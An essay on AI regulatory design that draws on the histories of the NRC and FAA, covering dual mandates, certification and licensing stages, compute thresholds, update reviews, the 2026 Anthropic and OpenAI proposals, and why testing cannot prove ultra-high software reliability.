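After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon wanted a separate regulator because he hoped it would license plants faster. His administration's bill would have renamed the commission and kept its regulatory division as it was. The Senate committee proposed a bigger change, with commissioners who would only regulate and separate directors for reactor safety, safety research and the protection of nuclear material from theft. An internal study had found the existing protection against theft "entirely inadequate".

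The split also came with more funding. Budget officials expected the regulator's operating budget to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in a year, with the largest increases for reactor safety and safety research, and its staff to grow from 1,400 to 1,923. In *Public Law 93-438* (1974), the U.S. Congress called for "adequacy of technical and other resources" in the same finding that regulation should be separate. The committee's bill guaranteed the regulator's staff access to the development agency's information and facilities, because most of the government's nuclear expertise would remain there.

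The new NRC had the final say on reactor safety, so the government's development plans were less likely to override its judgement. But being independent did not help it know which accidents to expect. Before Three Mile Island, regulators and engineers had concentrated on breaks in large pipes. The accident began with smaller mechanical failures, including a valve that stuck open, and the plant's operators made it much worse.

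An AI agency would face the same conflict of interest if Congress also put it in charge of subsidising AI companies or winning a technological race. Congress could easily separate these jobs by statute, but the regulator would also need its own research budget and a legal right to examine models, because most of the expertise would be in private companies, which have even less reason than another government agency to share bad news.

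### What Congress changed at the FAA in 1996

Under the 1958 aviation act, the FAA had to promote air commerce and encourage civil aeronautics as well as regulate safety. In *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, the former FAA inspector Martha Lunken recounts that this wording drew little attention until ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades on 11 May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. She writes that critics then accused the FAA of letting the airline cut costs at the expense of safety. That June, the Secretary of Transportation, Federico Peña, asked Congress to give the agency one primary mission, "safety and only safety".

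Congress responded that October with the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*. Its section titled "Elimination of dual mandate" made safety and security the FAA's highest priority and deleted some of the language about promotion. Despite the title, the section did not fully eliminate the dual mandate, because the agency kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote in the congressional conference report that they did not intend to require any changes in the FAA's "current organization or functions". They wanted "to address any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. But during debate on the report, a sponsor told the Senate that the FAA could now focus "solely and deliberately" on safety.

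It is hard to find evidence that the new wording changed the FAA's conduct. Unlike in 1974, Congress did not move any staff, money or decisions to another agency, so there is no obvious change to look for. Better aircraft and training could equally explain any later improvement in safety. The new wording did not prevent serious mistakes. In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Those crashes had several causes, and they do not show that the FAA's remaining duty to encourage aviation was one of them.

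The FAA still has a dual mandate for commercial space flight, because its launch office both licenses launches and promotes the launch industry. An AI law modeled on the office's statute would create the same conflict.

### The NRC's new mission statement

Congress has recently pushed the NRC's wording in the opposite direction. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 ordered the agency to rewrite its mission statement to say that it regulates efficiently and does not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

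Christopher Hanson, then chair of the NRC, argued in *Chair Hanson’s Views on SECY-24-0083* (2025) that this did not turn the agency into a promoter. An early draft of the bill would have amended the 1974 act, but the final version changed only the mission statement and left the agency's legal duties unchanged. Hanson also pointed out that a ban on unnecessary limits implies that some limits are necessary.

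Hanson proposed a mission statement close to the words of the act, but the commission chose a more enthusiastic one. The NRC (2025) now describes itself as protecting the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, "for the benefit of society and the environment". Hanson had objected to the last phrase because the NRC has no authority to weigh such benefits when it judges safety. If an applicant meets the requirements, the agency must by law issue a licence.

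David Wright, who had replaced Hanson as chairman by the time the agency announced the statement, said that Congress wanted the NRC to be "an enabler". But another commissioner, in a vote, quoted Wright as saying that the agency should not "lose sight of its non-promotional role". The NRC therefore does not have a dual mandate in law. It is hard to test whether its staff will behave as if it did, because the executive order of May 2025 and the overhaul of the agency's regulations followed so quickly. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, find real gains in efficiency from the current reforms but warn that poorly targeted changes could undermine public confidence.

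Congress has good reason to tell a safety agency to consider the drawbacks of its decisions, because the public will blame it for an accident but hardly notice a useful product that it delayed or refused. King thinks the NRC became obsessed with "regulation for regulation's sake" because no one restrained it. Congress could require an AI agency to avoid unnecessary delay and explain the costs of its rules, while leaving the promotion of American AI to another department. "Does not unnecessarily limit" is a reasonable phrase for that purpose. "Enabling deployment" is riskier, because an official could read it as a reason to approve a doubtful application.

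### Two jobs to keep out of the agency

A regulator that provides the service it regulates can have a conflict of interest even without a duty to promote an industry. The FAA runs air traffic control and sets and enforces the safety rules for it. The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA’s air traffic control safety conflict* gives an example from 2009, when a Northwest Airlines flight flew past its destination, Minneapolis. The FAA acted immediately against the pilots' licences but took no action against the controllers, who had taken more than an hour to alert the military when the rules allowed ten minutes.

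Others share the Reason Foundation's concern about the FAA regulating the air traffic control system it runs, though a few striking cases do not establish a general pattern. The foundation, a think tank, has campaigned since the 1980s to take air traffic control out of the FAA. In 1993 the National Transportation Safety Board wrote that the FAA fell short on safety in ways "it would not tolerate in an air carrier". In 2001 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the global aviation policy body, recommended that countries separate safety regulation from air traffic control. About 100 countries now get air traffic control from self-funded organisations, most of them overseen by a separate national regulator. Bills to do something similar in the United States passed a House committee in 2016 and 2018 but went no further, largely because owners of private and business aircraft opposed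 them.

Clinton Oster and John Strong, who study aviation safety, expect a modest benefit from dividing the responsibilities between two organisations. If controllers let aircraft fly closer together, an airport can handle more flights but may have less room for error. Someone has to make that choice whether there is one organisation or two, but with two, disagreements would be more public because neither could settle them internally.

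An AI agency could test models without creating this conflict, because testing is part of inspection. The conflict would arise if the agency also built models for other departments or ran the computing centres where companies trained their models. It would then have to judge its own security and decide whether to shut down its own service. Congress could give those jobs to another body and let the agency inspect that body like any other developer.

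An AI agency should also avoid controlling the market. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. An applicant had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, which allowed existing airlines to argue that the public already had enough. In four decades the board admitted no new company to the group of large national airlines. Congress began removing these controls in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The FAA kept its safety powers throughout, so regulating aircraft safety did not depend on regulating fares.

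An AI agency that asked whether the country needed another frontier developer would invite the same arguments from existing companies. Congress could prevent this with a rule like the one Hanson describes, under which anyone who meets the safety standard gets the licence. If Congress wanted to limit the number of frontier models because it thought the total risk was too high, it could write that limit into law instead of leaving officials to choose which developers get licences.

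### One agency or many?

The FAA and the NRC can tell fairly easily what they regulate, because aircraft and reactors are physical machines with a limited range of uses. Software that answers legal questions may also help to design a drug. An agency for "AI" could therefore end up regulating hospitals, banks, schools and airlines, all of which already have regulators.

In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (2024), Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue for relying on those regulators, at least in the near term. They say existing agencies can act sooner because a new one would take years to fund and staff. They also think teaching an aviation expert about AI is easier than teaching an AI expert about every industry that uses it.

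Corrigan and colleagues tested their approach on the FAA by looking for the laws and offices that already covered two possible uses of AI, in air traffic control and in systems on board aircraft. The FAA generally had the authority it needed, but it still had to update its procedures for checking software, testing systems, training staff, licensing pilots and protecting against cyberattacks. It also lacked AI specialists and good tests for AI systems, problems that Corrigan and colleagues expect across the government.

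The study by Corrigan and colleagues is convincing about AI inside an aircraft, because an autopilot has a definite job and the FAA knows what happens when it fails. But a model that could help someone attack a power grid may never be used in an aircraft, and the FAA would then have no reason to examine it. Corrigan and colleagues acknowledge that some chatbots may not fall neatly under any agency, and they do not rule out new powers to deal with them. The history they recount also raises doubts about how quickly agencies would act. In 2019 an executive order asked regulators to review their powers over AI, and the Department of Health and Human Services was one of the few to respond.

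A 2023 essay published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, makes a stronger objection to a new agency, though it does not represent the group's official position. The essay accepts that AI experts share a core of technical knowledge, but argues that deciding how police should use AI requires an understanding of policing, which does not help with cars or music. An agency responsible for every use would become "an economy-wide regulator" and take over decisions that belong to Congress and dozens of other agencies. The essay also predicts regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, because established companies could help write rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

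This is a good argument against a broad mandate, but a much weaker one against a narrow mandate. An agency that dealt only with frontier models and Amodei's four risks would need people who could test powerful models and judge the security of the companies that trained them, which is mostly the shared technical knowledge acknowledged in the essay. It would not need to know how a bank approves loans or a school marks essays. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body with a broader scope, covering both "sophisticated general purpose AI models" and "high-risk" ones. The "high-risk" category could bring back the problem of scope, since a hiring tool and a medical device might both qualify.

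Narrowing the mandate does not prevent capture and may make it worse. An agency that regulates only a handful of companies would deal constantly with the same executives and might depend on them for information. The essay's warning about regulators devoted to a single industry would fully apply to such an agency.

An agency with a narrow mandate also has to be able to say that a problem is someone else's responsibility. In the late 1960s nuclear plants were releasing warm water that could kill fish, and critics demanded that the Atomic Energy Commission stop it. The commission replied that the law gave it authority only over radiation. The Justice Department and federal courts agreed, but the public still blamed the commission. The commission made matters worse by opposing new powers unless coal plants faced the same rules. Congress eventually passed a law that covered both kinds of plant.

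An AI agency would face similar demands over lost jobs, biased decisions and false information. Congress could reduce the confusion by naming the agencies responsible for those harms in the law that creates the AI agency. The AI agency could then test a general-purpose model once and share the results with other regulators, which would examine the products that companies built on it. The FAA would still decide whether an airline could use the model in a cockpit, but it would not have to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

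### What a military exemption would mean

Neither the FAA nor the NRC covers the armed forces' own equipment. The military approves its own combat aircraft, and a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy oversees the reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, it gave the nuclear weapons programmes to the development agency, outside the NRC's control.

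These exemptions are workable because military machines, such as fighters and submarine reactors, are separate from the civilian machines that carry paying passengers or power cities. Congress has been less willing to exempt the military where the two kinds of machine meet. The two midair collisions in the spring of 1958 each involved a military aircraft, and the aviation act that Congress passed that summer gave the new agency responsibility for the airspace that military and civilian aircraft shared.

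A company can sell the same frontier model to an army and to the public. If the law exempted any model with a military use, a developer might avoid regulation by signing a defence contract before training began. Some of the worst risks are also the same for any customer. A thief could steal the weights from the developer's computers, or the developer could lose control of the model during testing.

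Congress could exempt the armed forces' use of a model without exempting the company that trains, stores and sells it. For models that the military trains itself, Congress could set up a separate safety office like the Navy's. For models that later move into civilian use, it could adapt a rule from the 1974 Senate bill, which gave the nuclear regulator authority over some of the government's demonstration reactors if they were meant to lead to commercial ones.

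The civilian agency would still need staff with security clearances, or it might not find out what the most capable models could do until a company applied to sell one to the public.

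## Deciding what needs approval and when

By the time a company applies to sell a frontier model, it has spent months training the model and may already be using it, so an agency that waited for the application would step in late. The FAA and the NRC both step in earlier. Each divides approval into several decisions, made at different times and on different evidence. Congress would have to choose which of these decisions an AI agency should make.

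### How an aircraft enters service

Flight tests supply much of the evidence about a new aircraft, so the manufacturer needs an experimental certificate to fly it before anyone knows whether the design is acceptable. *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists the purposes for which the FAA grants one. They include trying out new designs, showing that an aircraft meets the rules, training the applicant's crews and surveying the market, but not carrying paying passengers.

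The type certificate covers the design. Under eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the manufacturer applies with drawings and basic data, and the FAA normally judges the design by the safety rules in force on the application date. An application for an airliner stays valid for five years, which gives the engineers a fixed set of rules to design to. If the design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" intended to provide the same level of safety.

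The manufacturer does most of the testing. After the necessary ground tests, it must fly the aircraft for at least 150 hours to see whether everything works reliably, or 300 hours if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. Once the manufacturer has checked that the aircraft matches the design, it may not alter the aircraft before presenting it to the FAA for the agency's own tests. If the FAA finds that the design meets the requirements and has no unsafe feature, the manufacturer is entitled to the certificate, which normally has no expiry date.

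A manufacturer that already has one approved airliner can also get a provisional certificate for another after 100 hours of flight, while the official tests are still going on. The certificate lasts a year and comes with operating limits.

An airliner needs more than a type certificate before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer needs a production certificate, which shows that its factory can build the design consistently, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the design and is fit to fly. The airline needs its own certificate, which covers its maintenance, training and operations. Its pilots need licences and, for large aircraft, a rating for that type.

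An AI agency probably wouldn't need the production certificate, because a copy of a model is identical to the original, whereas a factory can drill a hole in the wrong place. Differences arise later, when a company runs the model for customers. For example, it might use a filter to catch requests about biological weapons in one product but not in another. An AI version of the airworthiness certificate would therefore have to cover the whole service, including its filters and monitoring.

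### How a reactor enters service

The NRC's older procedure, known as Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations, has two steps. A utility first applies for a construction permit and submits a preliminary safety analysis. The NRC can grant the permit before the design is complete, as long as the utility has identified the open safety questions and has a research programme that should answer them before construction ends. Later the utility submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence, which it needs before it can load nuclear fuel.

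Under this procedure, a utility can spend billions of dollars building a plant before learning whether it may run the plant. In 1989 the NRC added an alternative, Part 52, which moves most of the decisions to the start. A reactor company can ask the NRC to certify a standard design without naming a site. A utility can then use that design in its application for a combined licence, which authorises construction and, subject to conditions, operation. The licence lists inspections and tests, along with the results the plant must achieve. The NRC checks that the plant has achieved them before the utility loads fuel.

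Research and test reactors need a construction permit and an operating licence too, but the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to regulate them only as much as is necessary to protect the public and national security, so that varied research can continue. Larger research reactors face stricter rules, and one that produces more than 10 megawatts of heat counts as a testing facility and gets a fuller review. By comparison, a large power reactor produces more than 3,000 megawatts of heat. The NRC's current overhaul may change the details of all these procedures.

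Part 52 suits a technology whose designers can say in advance how the finished product will behave. AI developers cannot yet do that. They can specify how they will train a model, but they learn much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. Part 50 fits AI better because it lets work begin while some safety questions are still open.

A permit to train a model would have to do more than a reactor construction permit does. A reactor under construction contains no fuel and cannot melt down, but a model may be worth stealing halfway through training and is ready to use the day training ends.

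### One model's route to release

*Certified Safe* (2024) is the fullest attempt to adapt the FAA's procedure to AI, though some of its assumptions are now out of date. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy and divides the life of a model into five phases. The agency makes a decision before each new phase begins. An invented model, here called Heron, shows how the scheme would work.

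Heron's developer plans to train it with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Early in the design work, the company talks informally with the agency about which features it could show to be safe, and reports the planned amount of computation. Heron needs approval because it will be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The agency could also require approval for a model slightly below that threshold if its design was unusual.

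The company next applies for permission to train Heron. It describes Heron's design and training data, gives a timetable, and predicts Heron's test scores at several points during training. It also describes its safety measures and the security of its data centres. A board of agency officials and independent experts reviews the application. If the board finds the predictions unconvincing, or thinks a capable thief could break into a data centre, the company cannot start training.

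Training takes several months. At each agreed point the company saves a copy of the unfinished model and tests it. Suppose Heron scores somewhat higher than predicted. The company has to revise its later predictions and perhaps tighten security, but training continues. If Heron had already matched the best existing models a third of the way through, with much more improvement to come, the board could have ordered a pause.

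While the company trains Heron, it writes two documents with the agency. One lists the requirements that Heron must meet before release, and the other sets out a test for each requirement. Most requirements would be the same for every model, but the agency could add special conditions, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. For example, if early tests suggest that Heron will be able to use websites without help, the agency might require it to follow the instructions that site owners leave for automated visitors.

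The company then runs the tests on the finished model. The agency has full access to Heron and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company which ones. The testers must try to draw out Heron's worst behaviour using any means its users will have. The company had planned to let customers fine-tune Heron (train it further for their own purposes), so the testers fine-tune it too, and the fine-tuned model fails one of the requirements. The company could retrain Heron and repeat a large share of the tests, but it decides to withdraw the fine-tuning service instead, and the board approves Heron for release without it. Any use outside the terms of the approval is illegal.

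After release, the company and the agency retest Heron periodically, because people may find new ways to extend what it can do. The company reports incidents and admits inspectors. When it adjusts Heron to fix a weakness, it notifies the agency and keeps the model in service while the agency decides how many tests to repeat.

The order of these steps makes sense, and writing the requirements during training saves time. But *Certified Safe* does not say what the requirements should be. It gives its most serious rating, "deep", to the problems of writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them. Permission to train also depends on forecasts of the model's abilities, made before there is a model to test. The security check at that stage is easier to defend, because an inspector can examine a data centre before training begins. *Certified Safe* accepts that an agency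 might start with approval before release and add approval before training later, when theft becomes a greater danger.

### Using computation to stand in for danger

The scheme begins with a compute threshold because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. A developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, and computation is a fair guide to a model's ability. Training above the threshold is also hard to hide, since few data centres can do it.

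The NRC's 10-megawatt threshold for research reactors is similar but more reliable. A reactor's heat output is closely tied to how much radioactive material builds up in its core, and that relationship will be the same in ten years, whereas the relationship between computation and ability changes whenever someone finds a better way to train a model.

*Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using one sixty-fourth as many, far below the threshold. The paper also cites a rate of improvement at which each dollar would buy about four times as much computing after four years. Together the two trends would cut the cost of matching such a model from $150 million to about $600,000, close to a forecast in the paper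 of $1 million by 2028.

Cheaper computing is a reason to raise a fixed threshold, since more and more companies can pass it, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, since they make models below it more capable. *Certified Safe* suggests several levels that the agency could move, with only a duty to report at the lowest and the full procedure at the highest. Congress should at least avoid writing into law a single number that only Congress can change.

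The legislative framework that accompanied Amodei's essay (Anthropic, 2026) adds a financial test. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in *Certified Safe*, but only if it also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The financial test would keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper, but it would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on ability may eventually have to replace the one based on computation.

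An agency could combine the two now, using computation to determine which developers must register and run a standard set of tests, and the test results to determine which models need a full review. A model that used little computation but scored high on a biological weapons test would then get a full review, as long as its developer had been required to run the test. The computation threshold would therefore need to be low and the first set of tests cheap.

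### Using a model before release

A developer's engineers can use a model long before any customer does. They may have it write code or run experiments on the company's computers, where it could do damage. A thief could also copy the model during this period. A law that applied only to release would not cover these uses or risks.

The FAA's experimental certificate suggests one remedy, a permit for early use that lists the allowed purposes. Under such a permit, a company could test the model, gather evidence for approval and train its staff, but could not use the model in its ordinary business. AI research is the difficult case. The FAA's list includes research and development, but this means research into the aircraft itself, such as testing a new design concept. A company that used an unreleased model to design the next one might claim this purpose, though that use is more like carrying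 freight in an experimental aircraft. It is also close to automated research, one of Amodei's four risks.

A list of purposes would not be enough, because the FAA also protects the public by keeping most experimental flights away from crowded areas. Distance offers no such protection from a model that can reach other people's computers over the internet. The NRC's rules for test reactors address this kind of risk more directly. Although a test reactor has no customers, the NRC examines the site, the safety systems and the operators before it lets the reactor start. An AI agency could do the same for internal use by checking the company's security and its controls over what the model can reach. This review could be lighter than the one before release, since the agency would not have to consider what millions of outside users might do with the model.

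Enforcement would be harder than for aircraft or reactors. *Certified Safe* warns that a company could copy a model as soon as the supervised training ended and secretly use it. The paper calls this another deep problem and suggests that employees could help. In 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told American regulators that the company's diesel cars contained devices for cheating in emissions tests. Volkswagen had put these devices in 11 million vehicles. An AI law could protect and reward employees who report secret use of a model, but this would work only if some employees objected to that use.

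Both Anthropic and OpenAI would give the government more information about internal use, but neither would require permission for it. Anthropic wants developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones they sell. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for periodic assessments by government-certified outside organisations. At the current pace, a company could train a model, use it internally and replace it between reports.

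### When an update needs a new approval

The FAA sorts changes to an approved design by their effects. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The manufacturer can make such a change by a method the FAA has already accepted. Any other change is major, and the FAA must approve it based on new evidence. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole design again, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

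Aircraft engineers can usually tell which parts a change will affect. If they move a galley, they can calculate the effect on the aircraft's balance, and they know the engines will run as before. Nobody can yet trace the effects of further training through a model this way. *Certified Safe* cites several studies in which a modest amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. So a developer could honestly describe an update as small and be wrong about its effects.

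So an AI agency would do better to classify updates by test results than by the developer's description. Anthropic's framework has a similar rule for system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and risks. A developer would have to publish one when a new model is "materially more capable" in one of the four risk areas than any it has released before, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The agency could use the same two criteria to separate major updates from minor ones.

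Comparing each model only with the one before leaves a loophole. A developer could release ten updates, each only slightly more capable than the last, and never trigger a review. The FAA's rules allow something similar. Boeing got the 737 MAX certified as a change to a design the agency first approved in 1967. An AI agency could close the loophole by comparing every update with the last model that went through a full review.

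This matters in practice because developers update their models so often. *Certified Safe* assumed that each developer would release a new generation of model every one to two years. In autumn 2026, the leading companies were updating their flagship models every two or three months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for instance, was setting records on mathematics tests in September, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. At that pace, five developers would produce 20 to 30 updates a year, compared with at most five new models under *Certified Safe*'s assumption. If each review took three months, the agency would approve a model at about the time its successor was ready.

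Under the FAA's definitions, an update like GPT-6.2 Astra would almost certainly be a major change. Companies release new flagships because they can do more, and an AI agency would care about any appreciable effect on what a model can do. The update would not necessarily need the equivalent of a new type certificate. If the developer had only trained the existing model further, and its results in the four risk areas had hardly changed, the agency could repeat those tests and rely on earlier evidence for the rest. If the developer had trained a new model from scratch, most of the earlier evidence would no longer apply. The agency could not tell from the version number which had happened, so the developer would have to disclose how it made the update.

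The agency could speed this up by agreeing, when it approves a model, on how far the model's scores in each risk area can rise before a new review is required. The developer could then release any update that stayed within those limits as soon as the tests were complete. This would suit routine improvements, and it would give developers a reason to keep dangerous abilities in check, since an update that exceeded the limits would have to wait for a new review.

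### Can the government stop a release?

Anthropic and OpenAI published their proposals within ten days of each other in June 2026. Both proposals focus on catastrophic risks, and neither would require a permit for training. OpenAI's would assign testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the model | An independent organisation at first, perhaps a government agency later | CAISI |
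| When | Regularly, but not necessarily before a release | Before public release |
| If the evaluator finds a serious danger | An agency could impose fines, ban further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use | CAISI recommends changes; the developer decides, and publishes the findings and its response |
| If the evaluator lacks the time to do the job | Counts as a violation, for which the agency could ban further releases | The developer may release the model without penalty once the deadline passes |

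Anthropic's framework treats the power to block a release more tentatively than Amodei's essay does. It presents a set of options and suggests that policymakers might begin with a lighter one. The options that limit the agency most would require it to point to one of four violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than act on its own judgement of the risk. It might also have to ask a court for the remedy.

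The timing differs more from the FAA's. Since Anthropic does not require an independent evaluation before each release, a company could legally release a dangerous model and the agency might not learn of the danger until months later. The agency could then restrict the model, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft already in service, but the FAA also requires a type certificate, which keeps an unsafe aircraft from entering service.

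In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI says that strengthening CAISI can shift safety policy towards "preventing harm before it occurs". That is the right timing for an approval system, but OpenAI's blueprint would not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. If CAISI found that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the company could still release it the same day.

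Khan's (2026) commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which takes its title from OpenAI's blueprint, compares the arrangement to "a well-funded government red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Khan thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits would be enough pressure for most purposes. They would not be enough for the worst risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan also acknowledges the case for OpenAI's design, which is that it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

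An approval system on the FAA's model would combine the pre-release evaluation in OpenAI's proposal with the power to block releases in Anthropic's. It would be harder to pass than either proposal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law.

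Congress would also have to decide what happens when the agency is late. An aircraft stays out of service until the FAA issues its type certificate, however long that takes. Under OpenAI's proposal, the public would bear the risk of a late review instead of the developer, and that risk would be greatest when CAISI was busiest. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the agency to be limited more by scarce, expensive experts than by computing power.

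The FDA once had a short deadline too. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 act gave it only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly in other countries, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and strengthened the requirements for clinical trials. Even under the 1938 act, the FDA could refuse a drug if it acted in time, whereas CAISI could not refuse a model.

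Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension. Congress could combine this with something like the FAA's provisional certificate. A developer with an approved model already on the market could offer the new one to a restricted group of customers while the agency finished its tests, provided early results showed no serious danger. The company would lose less from the delay, and the agency could still refuse a full release.

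## Setting a safety standard and proving it is met

An agency that can refuse to approve an aircraft, a reactor or an AI model needs a standard for making that decision. Congress has given the FAA and the NRC only broad instructions. The FAA must set whatever minimum standards are necessary for safety, and the NRC must make sure that reactors provide "adequate protection" to the public. Both agencies have turned these instructions into numbers that engineers can work with, but nobody can confirm by testing the finished machine that it meets the most important ones.

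### One in a billion flight hours

The FAA's main rule for airliner systems sorts failures by how bad their effects would be. The latest version, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), describes in words, without numbers, how often each kind of failure is allowed to happen. The numbers are in a nonbinding guide, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity | Typical effect | Wording in the rule | Highest probability per flight hour in the guide |
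|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion |

A failure is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen even once in the working lives of all the aircraft of that type. Suppose 5,000 airliners of one type each fly 60,000 hours, or 300 million hours in total. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would then have about a one in four chance of happening at least once.

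The figure of one in a billion goes back to a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that airliners had a severe accident about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an airliner had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the result in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

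An AI agency could also start with a rough target and keep it if it worked. But the British regulators began with a known accident rate, and there is no such rate for AI catastrophes that have never happened.

To show that a design meets the target, the manufacturer's engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two computers fail in the same hour, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion. This is why aircraft have backups for critical systems. But if one failure in 100 has a cause, such as a fire, that disables both computers, the probability rises to one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit.

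Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes. They also look for hidden failures, because a backup may already have broken without anyone noticing. Under the 2024 rule, if two failures together would cause a catastrophe and one could stay hidden between flights, the probability that the hidden one has already happened must be no more than one in 1,000. To keep the combination to no more than once in a billion hours, the other failure can then happen no more than about once in a million hours.

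The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. But this protection depends on the manufacturer correctly judging how severe a failure would be, which Boeing failed to do with the 737 MAX. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of the aircraft's new flight-control software as "major" rather than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading from one sensor activated it before both crashes. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' mistakes, so no calculation would have exposed the error in Boeing's assumption.

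### Certifying software by how people wrote it

Engineers can measure how often a pump breaks because pumps wear out. Software does not wear out, but fails whenever an input reaches a mistake that has been in the code from the start. In an earlier guide, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA conceded that it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing.

The FAA judges software largely by how the developer produced it. Its advisory circular *AC 20-115D* accepts DO-178C, an industry standard that lists objectives for planning, writing and checking software and describes the evidence that shows a developer has met them. For example, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and show that their tests have exercised that code.

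The standard is strictest for software that could cause a catastrophe. According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, such software must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check 33 of them. Software that could cause only a major failure must meet 62, with independent checks on 8. The guide's limit on catastrophic failures is 10,000 times lower than its limit on major ones, but the list of objectives is only about 15 percent longer. The extra work probably makes the software more reliable, but nobody has shown that it does so by a factor of 10,000.

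Airliners have a good safety record with software certified this way. But most of that software does a narrow job that engineers specified in advance, and people wrote it line by line. An AI model's weights come from training, and an inspector cannot trace a requirement such as "refuse to help with biological weapons" to particular weights. An AI agency could still borrow some of the process, such as independent checks and careful records of training data, tests and versions. These would show that a developer had been careful, but not how often its model would do something dangerous.

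### Why testing alone would take three billion hours

It would be simpler to test the finished system until everyone was satisfied. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why this does not work for the most critical systems. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of *p* would have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

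(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small values of *p*, this works out to about 3/*p* trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. To show that a system fails less than once in 100 trials, the tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, the tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years to log that many hours.

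Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a whole ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 copies of the system running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Fixing mistakes during testing would not help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which researchers had removed mistakes from a program one by one, and estimated that the program would have needed 23 corrections to become reliable enough. Finding the last mistake alone would have taken more than 300,000 years of testing.

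Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software do not usually rigorously demonstrate that it is as reliable as it needs to be.

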